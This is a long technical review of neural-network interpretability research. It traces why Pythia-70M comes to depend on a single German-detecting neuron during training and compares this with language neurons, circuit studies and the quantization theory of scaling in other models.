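$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_1 \log p_1(w) + \beta_5 \log p_5(w) + \beta_s\, s(w) + c$$

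Here $p_1$ is the word's overall frequency, $p_5$ is its probability given the four words before it, $s$ measures how similar the word's meaning is to that of the preceding text, and $c$ is a constant.

The weight on frequency, $\beta_1$, rose first. It then fell while the weight on five-word sequences, $\beta_5$, rose, and finally both leveled off. This happened in every model, including two designs that are not transformers, and the curves were nearly identical across random seeds. In smaller models, $\beta_1$ stayed higher and $\beta_5$ stayed lower.

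The early part of the German timeline fits this common order. L3N669 directly raises the scores of frequent German tokens, which is a simple use of word frequency that takes the language into account. Models trained on different text and with different batch sizes show the same general order, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Pythia's training settings, though the warm-up may affect its timing.

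But these phases describe only the models' predictions, and only for English words. The German result is distinctive because the model changed internally with little effect on its trigram predictions. Two runs could produce the same curves for $\beta_1$ and $\beta_5$ while only one of them came to depend on a single German neuron. One could use the nine extra runs of the 70M model to measure how often this dependence develops, by picking the best German detector in each run at step 20,000, before its later importance is known, and ablating it at every checkpoint from then on.

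## Language neurons and late-growing reliance in other models

Larger models have language neurons too, usually hundreds for each language. Researchers can often change the language of a model's answers by intervening on sets of these neurons, but Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controls it. Pythia-70M's reliance on its German neuron keeps growing after the model has learned a skill, and something very similar happens in a model trained on computer code. Studies of grammar in larger Pythia models suggest that some growth of this kind happens because the same work becomes concentrated in fewer neurons.

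### Hundreds of language neurons in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. They asked it for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages including German. For each of the 54 prompts, they used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens. They measured how well each neuron's contribution separated the prompts in one language from the rest.

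Hundreds of neurons separated one language from the others well. They were spread throughout the network, with a large peak in the final layers, and none controlled the output language by itself. One of the best German neurons accounted for about 4.5% of the scores on German prompts and almost nothing on the others. It is in the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly, whereas L3N669 in Pythia-70M provides a German signal that later layers use to complete n-grams.

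Some of these neurons may not be specific to German. The automatic description of the last-layer neuron mentions both French and German phrases. Another neuron separated the German prompts perfectly, but its description mentions Dutch articles and conjunctions. None of the prompts were in Dutch, so a neuron that responds to both languages would still get a perfect score. The same could happen on the probe for L3N669.

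Each language also had only six prompts, which probably shared every word except the one whose opposite the model had to give. A neuron that responded to "Gegenteil" ("opposite") could separate the German prompts perfectly but be inactive on most other German text. The count of hundreds may therefore include neurons that respond to particular words as well as true context neurons.

A single neuron can still affect the output of a model this size. Arora and colleagues also asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

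Controlling the output language is also a stricter test of a neuron than the one used for L3N669. Removing L3N669 makes the model worse at predicting German, but doesn't necessarily make it switch to another language. Removing a neuron from Llama could likewise raise the loss on German by several percent without changing the language of any answer. The best comparison across model sizes is still between French neurons in two Pythia models, where the effect on loss was far smaller in the larger model.

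### Changing the output language with sets of neurons

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) selected language neurons in four models, including the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, by their activation-probability entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Here $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron is active, rescaled so that the shares for all languages add up to one. The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them.

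They first excluded neurons with weak activity, then kept the 1% to 5% with the lowest entropy. The counts depend heavily on the cut-off. At 1%, Llama had 284 German neurons, 61 English ones and 1,492 Tibetan ones, but at 5% it had 1,965 German neurons. One percent of Llama's neurons is about 4,600, but the counts for the 21 languages add up to about 10,000 because many neurons belong to more than one language. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, most of each language's set.

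To test what the sets do, Gurgurov and colleagues gave the model six short questions in each language and tried to make it answer in another. They switched off the neurons for the question's language by setting them to zero or a small negative value, and raised each neuron for the target language by its average activation on text in that language. A language classifier identified the language of the answer. In one successful case, the model answered the Russian for "Where are you from?" with "Ich komme aus Deutschland" ("I come from Germany").

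| Intervention on Llama 3.1 8B | Answers in the target language, 1% sets | Answers in the target language, 5% sets |
|---|---|---|
| Boost the target language only | 31% | 43% |
| Boost the target and switch off the source | 42% | 55% |

German was one of the easier targets, but interventions on hundreds or thousands of neurons failed about half the time overall. The experiment doesn't show how few neurons would be enough, because they were selected by how specific their activity was, not by how much they affected the output. Ablating the 284 German neurons one at a time and measuring the loss on German text would show whether one stands out as L3N669 does in Pythia-70M. Ablating them all together would show how much the model relies on the group.

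Gurgurov and colleagues also switched off the English neurons while the model answered 70 English questions. It answered a few in Spanish, French or Russian instead. Switching off the neurons for more languages shifted its answers towards others, such as Arabic and Chinese, but some English answers remained. Either the sets miss some of the neurons that signal English, or the words of the question are enough for later layers to continue in English.

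Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report a much higher success rate. They used the same entropy measure on Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 models, with 18 languages that did not include German. To steer the smaller version of each model, they held a language's neurons at values recorded on text in that language while the model completed factual sentences in a different language. The best values shifted the model towards the target language more than 90% of the time on average.

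But their score counts any shift, however small. An intervention that raised the probability of the Chinese answer from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and left the English answer at 0.9 would count as a success, even though the model would still answer in English. The 90% is therefore compatible with the lower rates in *Language Arithmetics*, which required the answer itself to change language.

In one control, Rahmanisa and colleagues set Gemma 2's English neurons to zero on Indonesian sentences. This was meant to deactivate the neurons, but it shifted the model towards English every time. A likely reason is that inactive neurons of this kind often have values slightly below zero, so setting them to zero raises them a little. When the researchers instead used a low value from each neuron's normal range, the shift occurred in only about 10% of cases. This is another reason to prefer a replacement value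 from real text, like the English average used for L3N669, over zero.

### Are neurons good units of analysis?

The German study treats one neuron as a meaningful part of the model. Researchers have debated for years how often that is justified, and several essays and studies added to the debate in October and November 2026.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. In a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

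Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in language models have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can have different functions. Pythia's neurons are never far below zero, so L3N669 effectively has one pole.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, defend neurons on different grounds in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, though the inputs look unrelated.

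They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This leaves open how often a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret and still have little effect by itself, which may be true of the language neurons in Llama.

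In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model needs on each token. The model activates only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the active experts and setting the rest to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Removing L3N669 alone raises Pythia-70M's loss on German by more than three times that percentage, although the models and texts are very different.

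*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. If a larger model uses many more neurons on each token, the typical neuron probably accounts for less of its prediction. This fits the shrinking effect of the French neuron, but it is only an average, and a few neurons could still have large effects.

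Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network's functions can be separate even when its neurons don't divide cleanly between them. They tried three methods of dividing a model's internal vector into one part for syntax and another for meaning. The most restrictive assigned each coordinate to one part. The second could rotate the vector first, so that each part combined many coordinates. The third allowed any well-behaved invertible linear map.

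The syntax part's score measured how much better it was than the meaning part at finding sentences with the same grammatical template. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means that only the syntax part found them. In one of the language models, the syntax part scored 0.33 with whole coordinates assigned, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general linear map.

But this test is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons, because Saha and colleagues used the output of a late layer, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. In a transformer, this output is normally the residual stream, whose single coordinates have no particular reason to be meaningful. They also tested the language models by retrieving similar sentences rather than by ablation, which they used on small recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing sets of units never damaged one task while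 sparing the other, but removing combinations of units did.

Both views could be right about different parts of the German circuit. L3N669 is a single neuron with a nameable function, while the completions that depend on it are spread over combinations of later neurons. A researcher could look for a German direction in Pythia-70M's residual stream and remove it in the same way as the neuron. If this raised the loss on German much more than removing the neuron does, L3N669 would carry only part of the model's German signal.

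### Growing reliance in a code model

None of the studies below repeats the German experiment or examines a language neuron in Pythia-70M. The closest is *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), which measures loss and reliance separately through training. The studies of grammar and semantic roles test how circuits change. The work on BLOOM tracks how easily a probe can identify the language of a text and how neurons for particular concepts come to be shared across languages.

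Wilam studied how OpenCoder-1.5B represents 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for", at 35 checkpoints from 4.2 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens of training. For each construct, Wilam compared every neuron's activation when the token had its grammatical role with its activation when the same token appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference, 7,373 out of 147,456, are the construct's carriers.

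For 16 of the constructs, the grammar largely determines some later token. Python requires a colon after "for x in y", for example. The loss at these positions settled by 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. It then stayed flat in 20 of the 24 series that Wilam tracked and rose in the other four. At three checkpoints, Wilam removed each construct's current carriers and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size.

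| Tokens seen | Median extra loss from removing carriers | 95% interval | Constructs with a positive effect | Constructs with a larger effect than all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Where Python allows only one next token, the normal loss is about 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. An extra loss of 0.40 would reduce the probability to 0.61. The effect is substantial, but it comes from removing thousands of neurons, while the German study removed one.

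The growth from 0.25 to 0.40 most resembles the German result because it happened after the loss had settled. It is also less certain than the earlier growth. The two intervals overlap heavily, which leaves the size of the growth uncertain, and the number of constructs that beat every random set stayed the same. Since Wilam measured the same constructs each time, comparing each construct with itself across the two measurements would be a better test than comparing the intervals.

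### Why L3N669 stays while the carriers change

In OpenCoder, the set of carriers was still changing at the last checkpoint for all 169 constructs, although more slowly than before. Only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. When Wilam removed that old set from the final model, the loss rose by 0.14 more than with random sets, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Neurons that dropped out of a construct's set later returned to it in 57% of cases, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set.

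L3N669, by contrast, was a good German detector from about step 3,000 until the end of training. This difference may come partly from how the researchers chose their neurons. Quirke and colleagues focused on the German detector with the largest effect, and most of the other 228 soon stopped detecting German. The top 5% of Pythia-70M's neurons would be 614 neurons, and much of that set could change during training even if L3N669 never left it.

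The training schedules also differ. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant over the period Wilam studied, while Pythia's falls to a tenth of its peak. In a separate branch of OpenCoder's training with a falling learning rate, the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly. But the training data changed at the same time, so Wilam could not tell which change caused the slowdown.

Other studies disagree about how long neurons keep their functions, partly because they measure different things. Wilam cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 906 facts in OLMo-7B and found that the top 1% of neurons for these facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. Wilam also cites Nandan and colleagues (2025), who followed "universal" neurons, which behave similarly in separately trained copies of a model. In GPT-2 Small, more than 80% of them persisted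 from step 100,000 to step 300,000. L3N669 may be more like these universal neurons than like the average neuron in a large set. One could check by looking for its counterpart in the other runs of Pythia-70M.

### Grammar circuits in larger Pythia models

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, every model chose the singular verb almost regardless of the subject. The median accuracy of the 410M runs was 96.9% by step 2,000 and fell to 91.7% by the end of training.

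To measure the circuit, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution at the subject's position, then counted how many of the top neurons they needed to account for at least half of the behavior. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number had to move the preference at least halfway towards the other verb.

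According to Wilam's summary, the number of neurons needed fell from 555 to a few dozen after accuracy had settled. The decline was uneven. Pythia-1B needed 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, and in two of the runs the number rose substantially at some point. But many of the same neurons were still in the set at the end, including 18 of the 21 that Pythia-1B needed at step 18,000.

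The attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb changed more. Pythia-1B used two heads early in training and a different one later. Yao and colleagues found that a group of neurons remained important throughout but began to pass its signal to the new head. This resembles the German circuit, where an early detector also gained new uses in later layers. The agreement result is stronger in one respect, because it covers several runs, and according to Wilam the heads changed in all of them.

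It also shows how reliance on one neuron can grow without any change in reliance on the group. If 500 neurons together account for half of a behavior, each accounts for 0.1% of it on average. If 25 neurons later account for that half, the average rises to 2%, and ablating one of the 25 would have a much larger effect than before.

The German signal could have become concentrated in L3N669 in the same way. The known German detectors don't fit this explanation well, because most had faded long before the trigrams came to depend on L3N669. But other neurons, too weak to count as detectors, could have carried part of the signal for longer.

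Concentration could also explain part of Wilam's result. The carrier sets always contain 5% of the neurons, so removing them will do more damage if the important work moves into the top 5%. One could check this by removing sets of increasing size at each checkpoint. If the effect of removing larger sets stayed constant while the effect of removing the 5% set grew, the work would have become more concentrated without the model depending on it more overall.

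Yao and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed Pythia circuits for four tasks and found that the underlying algorithm stayed stable while its components and the size of the circuit could change. Tigges and colleagues worked with whole feed-forward blocks and attention heads, so they could not have isolated a change in reliance on one neuron.

### Semantic roles and early reliance

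Aljaafari and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for semantic roles, which describe how a participant relates to an event, such as who performs an action. Wilam summarises their results for four roles and five runs of Pythia-1B. The model depended on the circuits by training steps 32 to 512. Their most important components had largely settled by steps 128 to 5,000, but the strengths of the connections between them kept changing until the end of training.

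As in the German timeline, the components of the semantic-role circuits form early and the connections between them keep developing, which is close to what Quirke and colleagues mean by a second-order circuit. But the model relied on the semantic-role circuits almost from the start, while ablating L3N669 had a negligible effect on the trigrams for the first 14% of training. A long delay between learning a skill and relying on the circuit is therefore not a general rule, even within the Pythia family.

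The comparison isn't exact, because a whole circuit can be necessary early in training even if no single neuron in it is. The semantic-role experiments also traced connections between components, while the German experiments removed one neuron. Removing each important component of a semantic-role circuit separately, at different points in training, could make the two comparable.

### Language identity in BLOOM

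Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked how easily a probe could identify a text's language from the internal vectors of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They trained a logistic regression for every layer at several checkpoints, using the layer's whole vector at one random token from each sentence.

At step 1,000, the probe identified the language well in every layer. At step 400,000, it was only 57% accurate in the first layer. Accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, then recovered to about its early level in the final layers. Average accuracy across layers declined mainly after step 100,000. Riemenschneider and Frank found that language identity became harder to read in the middle layers of several models and remained clear in the last ones, though the exact pattern depends on the type of model.

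They suggest that the middle layers come to represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and that the final layers need information about the language to choose the next word. Their experiments on concepts support this. They identified neurons for particular concepts, such as "earthquake", separately in each language, and the sets for different languages became more similar during training. Late in training, activating concept neurons identified from Spanish text made the model produce related text in English.

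Most of the early German detectors in Pythia-70M also disappeared, but they did so by step 5,000, much earlier than the decline in BLOOM. The probes also measure different things, because a probe on the whole vector can combine weak evidence from many neurons and could still identify German after most individual detectors had faded. A mostly English model also benefits less than BLOOM from developing representations that many languages share.

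The BLOOM result also can't show whether reliance on language information grew, because Riemenschneider and Frank did not remove that information and measure the loss. Applying their method to Pythia-70M could still help explain why reliance on L3N669 grew. If German became harder to read from the earlier layers after step 20,000 but stayed clear after layer 3, later layers would have fewer other sources for the signal that L3N669 provides. If German stayed equally clear everywhere, that explanation would be less likely.

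## Why a gate would form when the loss does not fall

Training changes a model's weights to lower its loss. Yet Pythia-70M came to depend on L3N669 to predict the selected German trigrams over more than 100,000 steps in which its loss on them barely fell. Quirke and colleagues call the circuit's formation a mystery. They speculate that the circuit reduces interference from superposition. If so, most of the benefit would be in other text.

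That is possible because each training step responds to the loss on a whole batch of text. In the simplest form of gradient descent, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L$, where the gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the average loss over all tokens changes with each weight. The loss on the trigrams, $L_T$, then changes by about

$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_T \cdot \nabla L$$

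If the two gradients are perpendicular, this is zero, and training can change the weights a lot without affecting the trigram loss. The trigrams are a tiny share of the training text, so other tokens determine nearly all of $\nabla L$. A flat trigram loss therefore doesn't show that the gate was useless.

### How shared neurons misfire

The interference account starts from n-grams that share neurons, such as "social security". All the neurons Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words had higher recall than precision, so they had more false positives than false negatives.

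Suppose that three neurons of this kind together recognise the start of a German word, and that each is also active on 2% of other tokens, independently of the others. All three are active together on only 8 in a million of those other tokens, but exactly two are active on about 1,200 in a million. If the German sequence itself occurs once in a million tokens, exactly two of the neurons are active without it about 1,200 times as often as it occurs. Each time, the later layers may slightly raise the score of a German word ending where it is almost certainly wrong.

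Raising the threshold for the completion would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also weaken the completion in German. Gating the completion through L3N669, as in the earlier threshold example, avoids this trade-off, and this one German neuron can gate every German n-gram.

### A benefit outside German text

Even a small improvement on English could outweigh a large one on German. If stray German completions lower the probability of the correct English token by 0.1% on average, they add 0.001 to the English loss. Suppose again that one training token in a thousand is German. Removing the stray completions would then reduce the overall loss by as much as lowering the loss on every German token by 1.0. A drop of 0.001 would be too small to see on a chart of the English loss.

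This could also explain why the gate formed slowly. Learning that "it" follows "ön" and "he" can reduce the loss on that token by several units, which gives a strong gradient whenever the word appears. Suppressing faint misfires reduces the loss on any one token very little, so the gradient for forming the gate would be much weaker.

The account also requires the old, ungated completion to fade, because it wrongly predicts German completions in English text. The rise in the ablated loss fits this, since ablation sets the neuron to its average value on English text, and the model should have learned to suppress German completions at that value. But Quirke and colleagues proposed the idea after seeing these results, so the results don't test it.

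Models in other experiments have also changed internally in useful ways that did not show in a loss curve. In grokking, for example, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Training accuracy is already high by then, so the gain appears only in the test results. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a different pattern, in which a model gradually builds internal features while it still performs poorly, then suddenly masters the task. Grokking is the closer comparison because Pythia-70M had learned the German trigrams before the gate formed.

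### Switching the neuron on in English text

If the gate exists to suppress misfires, the finished model should make fewer wrong German completions in English than it did at step 20,000, and switching L3N669 on should bring them back. The checkpoints are public, so one could test this as follows:

1. Collect places in English text where the last two tokens partly match the start of a German trigram, such as "he" after a token other than "ön".
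2. Run the step-20,000 and final checkpoints on this text, first with L3N669 left alone and then with it held at that checkpoint's average activation on German.
3. Count the places where the model gives the trigram's third token a probability above 1%, although a different token comes next.

The counts below are invented, but show the result that the interference account predicts.

| Wrong German completions per 10,000 places | Neuron left alone | Neuron switched on |
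|---|---|---|
| Step 20,000 | 40 | 42 |
| Step 143,000 | 10 | 45 |

The benefit is the fall from 40 to 10 wrong completions in the first column. The 45 in the second column shows that the gate is responsible, because a model that had only become better at English would make fewer wrong completions in both columns. If the first column had stayed at 10 throughout and only the second had risen, the later layers would have come to use the neuron without preventing any mistakes.

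L3N669 also raises the scores of common German tokens directly, which could inflate the second column. One could avoid this by letting layers 4 and 5 respond to the raised activation while keeping the neuron's direct contribution to the output at its normal value.

Quirke and colleagues did not run this test, and nobody else appears to have published it. The closest experiment is in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), which forced sets of language-specific neurons to be active while models generated text. This made the models more likely to write in the chosen language, and even made BLOOM models write German, which their training data did not explicitly include. Activating language neurons can evidently produce German that nothing in the prompt calls for. But the experiment concerned the language of whole texts, and testing the interference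 account requires counting particular mistakes at different points in training.

### The quantization model

The slow growth of the gate is also relevant to a broader theory of how models learn. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. The theory is meant to explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities often appear suddenly.

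The theory assumes that a model has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most useful quanta first. It also assumes that a few quanta are needed very often and most of them rarely, following a power law. The $k$-th quantum helps on a share of tokens

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the shares fall and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes them add up to one. If learning a quantum lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the tokens that need it, then the average loss after $n$ quanta is about

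$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

Each quantum abruptly lowers the loss on its own tokens, but the total loss falls smoothly because there are many quanta and most have tiny effects. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.083 from the losses of six Pythia models of different sizes. At that value, learning ten times as many quanta removes only about 17% of the loss above the floor $a$.

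They first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on a subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

In real text, only a few tokens became predictable abruptly at one model size, while predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. If the theory is right, predicting a polygenic token depends on several quanta.

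Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model, the same size as the one with the German neuron. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients mean the model used similar internal parts. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes declined with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but not strong evidence for it.

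### Does the German circuit contradict the theory?

Quirke and colleagues don't claim to refute the quantization model, but they think their result complicates it for two reasons. First, the sudden early phase, in which the model learned both the trigrams and how to detect German, looks like what the theory predicts, but the learning-rate warm-up may have caused it. Second, the gate didn't seem to lower the loss when it formed. The theory orders quanta by how much they reduce the loss, so it doesn't obviously explain a change that doesn't reduce it. They suggest that circuits which rearrange existing mechanisms may differ in kind from those that directly lower the loss, and may not form suddenly.

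A defender of the theory could reply that the gate is many small gates that each formed abruptly. If each of the 189 trigrams took 2,000 steps to become dependent on L3N669, and these changes were spread evenly over the last 123,000 steps, about three trigrams would be changing at any moment.

The average reliance would then rise smoothly. But if each trigram went from no reliance to a similar, high level, the median would stay near zero until about half had switched, and then jump. A gradual rise in the median would be evidence against this version of the reply, although it could also happen if the jumps differed greatly in size.

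*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) makes the idea of many small jumps more plausible. It introduces POLCA, a method that breaks down changes in the loss by direction in weight space and then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. In models of arithmetic and English, POLCA revealed abrupt improvements on small groups of related examples that were not visible in the average loss. One could apply it to Pythia-70M by following the weights that connect L3N669 to the later layers and looking for English examples whose loss falls as those weights change.

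Small jumps explain only why the growth looks gradual. Each jump would still need some benefit, and the trigram loss shows almost none. The reply works best combined with the interference account, in which each small gate would slightly lower the loss on English. It also risks making the theory impossible to test, because any smooth curve can be divided into small enough steps. Michaud and colleagues concede that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that treating learning as smooth could be simpler.

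Later work has changed other parts of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. As an alternative, the paper offers the Domino model, in which skills form one after another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent and additive, leaving out how some skills build on others. Michaud and colleagues had already raised the same concern.

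*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on training checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. The German circuit is a clear example of this dependency, because it was assembled from a German detector and trigrams that the model had already learned. But a composite task is normally something the model couldn't do before, whereas Pythia-70M could already complete the trigrams.

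The theory is still used despite these problems. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, adopts its assumptions to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should also learn more efficiently.

### Moving work without changing the loss

The gate may also have formed without any benefit like the one Quirke and colleagues propose. In a simplified model, two routes raise the score of "it". One works without L3N669 and adds $x$ to the lead of "it" over a single rival, while the other requires the neuron and adds $y$. The loss depends only on $x + y$ when the neuron is intact, and only on $x$ when it is ablated.

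| $x$ | $y$ | Intact loss | Ablated loss | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Pythia-70M seems to have moved down a table like this one. According to the interference account, it did so because the ungated route misfires in English, but the cause could be something else.

Wilam considered five possible causes for a similar puzzle in OpenCoder, where the neurons that carry a Python construct kept changing after the loss had settled.

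| Possible cause | What it predicts | What Wilam found |
|---|---|---|
| Free drift: noisy updates move weights in directions that don't affect the loss | A steady pace of change, slower for common constructs | The pace kept falling, and common constructs changed no more slowly |
| Displacement: new learning takes over the neurons | More change where other constructs' sets grow | A very weak link (rank correlation 0.09) |
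| Branching: a neuron's role spreads to related constructs | Neurons that leave one set respond more to related constructs | No more than to unrelated ones |
| Equivalent implementations: training moves between sets of neurons that do the same job | Stable predictions, and neurons that leave and return | Both |
| Weight decay: the optimiser shrinks every weight slightly at each step | Movement even where the gradient is zero | Weights in the one layer measured grew by over 80%; the decay setting is unknown |

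In Wilam's best-supported explanation, noisy updates move the model among arrangements that work equally well, within limits that tighten over time. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights in the measured layer moved 65% as far as a free random walk would have early in training, and 30% as far late in training. Wilam doesn't know what tightens the limits.

These causes are meant to explain why the neurons keep changing. Applying them to L3N669 takes some extra steps, because the German case also requires explaining why reliance on the neuron moved in one direction.

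**Drift.** Noise could move the model down the table of routes, because training constrains the intact loss but not the ablated loss. It could equally move the model the other way, to $x = 4$ and $y = -1$, where removing the neuron would help. If drift alone were responsible, ablation would raise the correct token's lead about as often as it lowers it in a random sample of German trigrams, whereas the interference account predicts that ablation mostly lowers it. The 189 selected trigrams can't distinguish these accounts, because Quirke and colleagues chose them for the damage ablation causes.

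The growth in reliance on ordinary German is some evidence against undirected drift, but it isn't conclusive. Undirected drift could also increase average reliance, because a fall in the lead raises the loss by more than an equal increase lowers it. For example, if half the trigrams moved from $y = 0$ to $y = 1$ and the other half to $y = -1$, with the sum of the routes fixed at 3, average reliance would rise by about 0.02.

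**Gains hidden by averaging.** The trigram loss did improve marginally after the early phase, and even a slight slope is enough for gradient descent to keep changing the weights. If such gains built the gate, the trigrams that improved most should tend to be the ones that came to rely most on the neuron. The average could also hide better predictions on some trigrams that were offset by worse predictions on others, the sort of pattern that Kangaslahti and colleagues designed their method to find.

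The gate may also have helped while other parts of the model got worse. Small Pythia models lose some of their abilities late in training, so the loss could stay flat because an improvement and a decline cancel out. The retraining experiment suggested earlier, with L3N669 held at its English average, would show any such improvement unless another neuron took its place. The experiment should measure the loss on English as well as on the trigrams, since the English loss should also rise slightly if the interference account is right.

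The model may have had several redundant ways of completing the trigrams and gradually come to rely on the one that uses L3N669. Wilam's finding that predictions can stay stable while neurons change makes this plausible. Redundancy also fits the flat intact loss and the rising ablated loss, but it explains only how the shift could happen without raising the intact loss. In OpenCoder, many of the neurons that left a construct's set later came back, whereas Pythia-70M's reliance on L3N669 kept growing, so something probably favored the route through that neuron.

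Displacement could have produced the gate. If newly learned English features took over the neurons that supported the ungated completions, those completions would weaken, and the gradient would strengthen the gated route to compensate. This is close to the interference account, except that the gate would form to restore completions that had already weakened. If this happened, the later neurons should have acquired new English uses shortly before the trigrams became dependent on L3N669. Wilam's weak correlation offers only slight support for displacement in OpenCoder, and nobody has looked for it in Pythia-70M.

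Weight decay could also explain why a gate forms. One German signal shared by many n-grams may need less total weight than a separate, ungated route for each, so decay would slowly favor sharing even if the predictions stayed the same. Weights grow in OpenCoder, which is evidence against decay as the main cause there, but decay could still have a small, steady effect. Retraining Pythia-70M without weight decay would test this. If decay is responsible, reliance on L3N669, or on whichever German neuron formed in the new run, should grow much less.

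Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. This would help distinguish drift from a steady push. At a constant rate $\eta$, $D$ independent steps move a weight by about $\eta\sqrt{D}$, while $D$ steps in the same direction move it by $\eta D$. If the number of steps quadruples, a drifting weight would move about twice as far, and a weight under a steady push would move four times as far. In Pythia-70M, the weights to follow are those that connect L3N669 to the neurons in layers 4 and 5.
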